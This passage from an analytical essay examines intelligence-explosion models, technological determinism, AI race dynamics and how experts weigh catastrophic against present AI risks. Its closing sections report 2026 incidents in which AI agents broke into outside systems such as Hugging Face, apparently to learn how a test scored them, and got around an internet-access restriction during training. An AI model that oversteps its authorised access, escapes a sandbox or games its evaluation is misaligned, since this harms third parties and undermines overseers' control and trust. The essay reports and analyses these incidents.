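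How soon f could rise depends partly on whether researchers can do without more computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily the companies could substitute labour for computing power. In their baseline model, labour can readily replace computing power, but in a second model, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, it hardly can. Data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to show which model is right. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

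Economists who include the rest of the economy get more dramatic results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if machines take over tasks fast enough. The weak point is the starting condition, because the six years begin only once software research is fully automated, which nobody has achieved.

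Even then, growth might never reach infinity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it can do so at a finite date only if the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once, rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes three months and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, capability rises about a thousandfold in the first year and tens of millions of times in the second. That is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at every date. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its generations were a month or two apart at best. For Ord's condition to hold, that interval would have to fall to days and then minutes, including training and testing.

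## Inevitability, human choice and the judgement of catastrophic risk

Every estimate of the loop's speed assumes that people will keep running it. Chalmers made an exception for defeaters such as a ban, but many writers on the singularity and the Fourth Industrial Revolution make no such exception. They describe a future that arrives by itself and that people can only prepare for.

Scholars call this view technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) defends the main alternative, that technology and society shape each other. Determinists have a point about physical limits, since no law can remove a computer's need for energy, but they tend to overlook the people who pay for a technology, regulate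 it or refuse to use it.

A prediction that something will happen whatever we do is easy to confuse with a warning that it will happen unless we act, but the two call for opposite responses. We can't prevent an eclipse, so the sensible response is to protect our eyes. A cracked dam will fail unless engineers repair it, so someone who responds only by preparing for a flood has misunderstood the warning.

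Kurzweil treats the singularity as an event that people can predict but not prevent when he calls it our destiny, and Altman did the same in 2021 when he called the coming future "unstoppable". Goode and *Culture in the Code* (2026) both criticise optimists and pessimists for taking the arrival of AGI for granted. This is true of some pessimists, but anyone who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence must think that a ban could work.

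### Job forecasts as fate

Hardly anyone writing about the Fourth Industrial Revolution openly defends determinism. In *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?*, the economic sociologist Morgan (2019) argues that consultancies, think tanks and economists have nonetheless produced a "quasi-determinism". Their message to workers is that the future is coming and they had better get used to it. He thinks this message gets much of its authority from job forecasts, above all Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47 percent.

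Frey and Osborne asked technology experts whether machines could do the main tasks of 70 occupations, yes or no. They then refined an algorithm until it reproduced the experts' answers, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk, and they employed 47 percent of American workers. The Bank of England applied the method to Britain and got 35 percent. Researchers for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treated each occupation as a bundle of tasks, only some of which a machine could take over, and put the figure for the United States at 9 percent.

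Morgan objects that the algorithm's success shows only that it agrees with the experts, who may be wrong. The method also leaves out new kinds of work, changes to existing jobs and whether employers will choose to install the machines, so no future level of employment could confirm or refute the estimate. American employers had some 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, when the estimate came out, but this does not refute it, because Frey and Osborne had said only that the jobs were susceptible to automation. Newspapers nevertheless printed the figure as a forecast.

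Morgan goes too far when he denies that the OECD figure is more likely to be accurate than the original. The gap between 47 and 9 percent comes mainly from one assumption about whether a job survives when a machine takes over part of it. Researchers can check this assumption by following occupations over time.

Morgan is more persuasive about how officials used the numbers. In 2015 Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, told British trade unions that the choices were to relax (work less), retrain or redistribute. Three years later the Bank's governor, Mark Carney, preferred an estimate of about 10 percent and recommended lifelong retraining. Morgan complains that both men left most of the adjustment to individual workers, and that the government had no forum where the public could discuss which changes it wanted. He also cites a 2016 survey in which 72 percent of Americans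 said that workers were responsible for finding their own training. The survey fits his account, but Americans have long valued self-reliance, and he has no evidence that the forecasts changed anyone's mind.

Irani, who studies technology and labour, gives a more concrete example in *Hype, Profit, Labor and Agency*. She argues that talk of inevitable automation discourages workers from demanding better wages on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for small sums. Someone who expects a job to disappear may well see no point in bargaining over it, but could also ask for more money while it lasts.

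### One future for two countries

Kasper Schiølin, a researcher in science and technology studies, uses the term "future essentialism" for treating one possible future as if it were already on its way. In his study of how Denmark took up the Fourth Industrial Revolution, he found that the World Economic Forum alternates between hope and alarm in its texts, announces a new epoch and presents the change as inevitable.

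In a newspaper article, *Fourth Industrial Revolution: The revolution from above*, Jeremy Baskin and Schiølin compare Denmark with South Africa. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, set up a "disruption council", partly on the advice of Rob Nail of Singularity University. A former director of Uber ran the government's disruption taskforce. In South Africa, President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a 30-member commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution and decided to chair it himself. Both governments also entered partnerships with the Forum on research centres. The two countries adopted almost the same plan even though South Africa, with an economy about the same size as Denmark's and ten times as many people, has about a tenth of Denmark's average income.

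The Forum also helped spread the plan through a ranking of how ready countries were for the future of production. Denmark scored 7.20 and South Africa 5.02. The scores rely heavily on surveys of business executives, and a country scores higher if its rules make it easier to hire and fire people. A government that tries to rise in the ranking is therefore partly trying to please the executives who answer the survey.

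These similarities are good evidence that the governments copied a template. They are weaker evidence of fatalism, because a small country like Denmark can't do much about the pace of AI research in California. Danes can still decide how their hospitals, schools and police use more capable AI when it arrives. Nail's visit is also a rare direct link between a singularity institution and a government's plans for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, though taking his advice on disruption did not commit Rasmussen to believing in superhuman machines.

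Chris Barton, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, argues in Technology and Society that the case for the Fourth Industrial Revolution is circular. Its promoters assume that the present is a break with the past, so they count the technologies they favour as revolutionary, then cite those technologies as proof of the break. His example is ride-sharing, which Schwab praises for providing transport to people who don't own a car, although buses and walking do that too. Promoters still treat ride-sharing apps as part of an inevitable future, for which workers must acquire new skills.

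Barton thinks this determinism is reason enough to reject the whole concept, but that is too quick, because people can describe a real change in fatalistic language. Schwab also insisted that people could shape the revolution. But they can shape little of it if the destination is fixed and they may only choose how to prepare. The Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola, whom Ruth Castel-Branco and Hannah Dawson quote in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: a seductive idea requiring critical engagement*, says the idea is seductive because it seems apolitical.

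In *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, the futurist Richard Slaughter (2024) argues that this fatalism arises because people in Silicon Valley equate technical innovation with progress so completely that they no longer notice the assumption. Nicholas Negroponte, who ran a media laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1995 that the digital age was "like a force of nature" and could not be stopped. In response to such claims, Slaughter proposes new public bodies to assess technologies before companies release them. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment but closed it in 1995.

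This is one of the more practical proposals in the literature, because choosing a future requires someone whose job is to compare the options. But Slaughter also thinks that countries won't trust one another enough to manage advanced technology until humankind can "live at peace with itself". If he is right, much of the choice he wants to restore won't be possible until then.

### If we don't build it, someone else will

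Vinge's reply is that the race for superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it, since a law against them would only ensure that somebody else got them first. This argument does not require technology to have a will of its own, only that competition leaves the people who make every decision with one sensible option.

Whether he is right depends on what a company can gain by racing alone. Suppose a company values the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers better for the company:

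| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

Let q be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will pause. Pausing is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), so the company should pause if q is above two thirds. If it expects its rival to race, it will race too, although both would prefer that neither did. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so even complete trust that the rival would pause would not change the decision.

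Vinge's argument requires something like the 12, and Fisher and Severini's requires something like the 8. Fisher and Severini think that believing AGI is inevitable intensifies the race to build it. They add a third runaway process, a "competition explosion", to the two that Chalmers described. They also think companies and governments would have more room to act if they admitted how hard it is to be confident that AGI is coming.

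Interviews about the open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, give some support to each set of numbers. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), then students at MIT, contacted 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Hardly any of them had expected a pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop, which fits the 8. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone with a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way, which fits the 12. The sample is small and includes only people who signed. Still, if even the signatories did not expect a pause, a company had little reason to expect its rivals to stop.

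Politicians have also taken up the belief. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how industry witnesses repeatedly called AI unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia said that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, concluded that attempts to pause AI were not feasible. Thinking that AI was unstoppable narrowed his options, but he still supported regulation. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers of the most advanced systems.

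There are historical examples of both kinds of race. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. By contrast, nobody is known to have cloned a human being, though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. A cloned baby would give a country no military or commercial advantage, so weapons are probably the closer comparison to AI. Even so, the American decision shows that a great power can stop without waiting for its rival.

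### The pauses of 2026

Taken literally, Vinge's claim that people would stop at nothing has proved false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

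In September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The company then paused other training of its most capable models and most of their use of outside tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. The company chose to take these steps even though delaying a flagship product is expensive.

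A weaker version of Vinge's argument still holds. OpenAI paused because its own systems had misbehaved, and its rivals did not wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the second incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This means Anthropic would not accept the outcome scored as zero in the table.

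The companies' leaders said much the same in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The roughly twofold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic dates from the month after Amodei's essay.

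This record suggests a correction to Fisher and Severini. Amodei called for a slower pace in the same essay that said recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. So the belief that AGI is near can be a reason to slow the race rather than speed it up. The damaging belief is that rivals will carry on regardless. Better philosophy of history would do little to change that belief, but inspections and treaties might. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a very small step towards trust between rivals.

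### Preparing for a modest chance

If people can still choose, they have to decide how much weight to give an outcome that may never happen. The usual argument for preparing does not require the singularity to be likely. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the typical researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent. If preparation removed a tenth of that risk, the chance would fall by half a percentage point. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is equivalent on average to saving about 40 million lives, not counting later generations.

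The 5 percent figure is uncertain, because the same survey's forecasts changed considerably with the wording of a question. But if the true figure is a hundred times smaller, the result is still 400,000 lives. People who favour preparation find it reassuring that the argument holds even if the estimate is badly wrong. Critics find this suspicious, because anyone could invent a small chance of saving everybody and use the same arithmetic to justify almost any project.

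A better objection is that preparation can do harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control of it. They reject technological determinism, including the idea that AI will decide its own future. They worry that people who fear a superintelligence will try to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. That would concentrate power and reduce competition, and a single failure could then affect everyone.

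They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents, wherever they come from. For example, a language model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages however they were written.

Their objection means that any risk a policy creates must be weighed against the risk it removes. If a policy reduces the risk of losing control of AI from 5 percent to 4.5 percent, but raises the risk of an equally bad dictatorship from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, it has no net benefit, however large the stakes. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) gives their worry some support, since it also describes people who warn of extinction as pressing for centralised control.

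But the advice to rely on resilience depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast. Society can strengthen its defences over decades, but it couldn't do much if AI went from assisting researchers to surpassing them in a year. Better security at AI companies, outside evaluators and compulsory accident reporting make sense on either forecast, because they would help against both a runaway system and an ordinary, badly built one. The choice is harder for measures such as a ban on open models, which could prevent a disaster if AI is about to become extremely dangerous but would mostly protect large companies if it isn't.

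### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think that the pursuit of AGI has the wrong priorities. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) they argue that engineers can test the safety of a system built for a specific purpose, but not of one that is supposed to do everything. They also argue that companies use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid answering for the harm their present systems do, especially to marginalised groups. They trace the goal of AGI to the eugenics movement, though the origin of the idea can't show whether the risk is real.

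Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' common claim that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout.

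*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called the distant risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. If she was biased, it was against the people whose warnings she found harmless in this respect, which makes the finding more credible. According to the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments measured what people felt after reading some headlines. A person's worry can easily grow, but parliamentary time and research budgets are limited, so time or money spent on extinction is unavailable for other issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, counting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also reports the opposing view of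 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument, including the claim that political leaders now write laws for future systems instead of present ones. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside the discussion of extinction. This evidence is useful but doesn't quite settle the matter, because AI as a whole became a much bigger subject after 2022, and attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar legislatures or funding bodies, some of which heard more of those warnings than others.

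The 2023 letter gives one reason to expect the two concerns to support each other. It warned about losing control of civilisation, but most of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec did not foresee an apocalypse. They talked about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. People with very different worries all asked the companies to slow down.

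Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, raise more concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Some of the team work for an organisation that campaigns on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Their result is compatible with the Zurich experiments, since a headline can make people more worried without persuading them to write to a politician.

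### Catastrophe without a singularity

Experts' concerns also make the choice between distant and present risks seem less sharp. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists which three of 24 kinds of risk they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030.

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
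| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the specialists had each chosen three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5 percent of them would have picked any given risk, so even the leading worry was only about twice as popular as chance would predict. The specialists did not agree on much. But the first four risks on the list require no machine cleverer than a person, and at least the first two could be catastrophic. A government could use today's surveillance systems to make itself impossible to remove. The five-year limit favours risks that already exist, though, and a question about the next 50 years might have produced a different list.

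Some researchers also describe a gradual catastrophe, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back. This would not require a sudden explosion of intelligence. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises these scenarios for focusing on the technology's momentum and neglecting the people and institutions that would have to give up control at each step. Voters, courts or trade unions could refuse at any step. A gradual scenario is therefore more open to human choice than a sudden one, provided that people notice what they are giving up.

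An intelligence explosion might not be a catastrophe if the machines stayed as docile as I. J. Good hoped. The likelihood of an explosion and the likelihood of disaster are separate questions, and evidence about one is often little help in judging the other.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached the systems of outside organisations during security tests, and Musk cited such incidents when he announced the singularity. Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge professor, told Live Science that the Hugging Face case was "incompetence on both sides". Engineers routinely isolate software that they don't trust. He had helped to design a system that lets researchers work safely on confidential health records, and Britain's financial regulator tests automated trading programs in isolation. He thought that the AI companies lacked the expertise to do the same, and that the attack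 used unsophisticated methods. Marcus added that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, which were not in place for the test, would have prevented the attack.

They are right that none of this demonstrates a singularity. The agents did not design better successors, and they were pursuing the tasks that people had set them. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, and their behaviour was also a problem. Nobody had asked them to break into another company, and METR's investigation in August concluded that they had done so mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

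The second incident, in September, makes Crowcroft's explanation less comforting. OpenAI had by then spent weeks strengthening its controls, and an agent still got past one of them. Crowcroft could reply that this control was weak too, and he may be right. In that case the danger depends on the security companies actually have, which is evidently worse than what a competent engineer could provide. A fair test of the two explanations would be to let outside specialists such as Crowcroft build the isolation and see whether the agents still get out.
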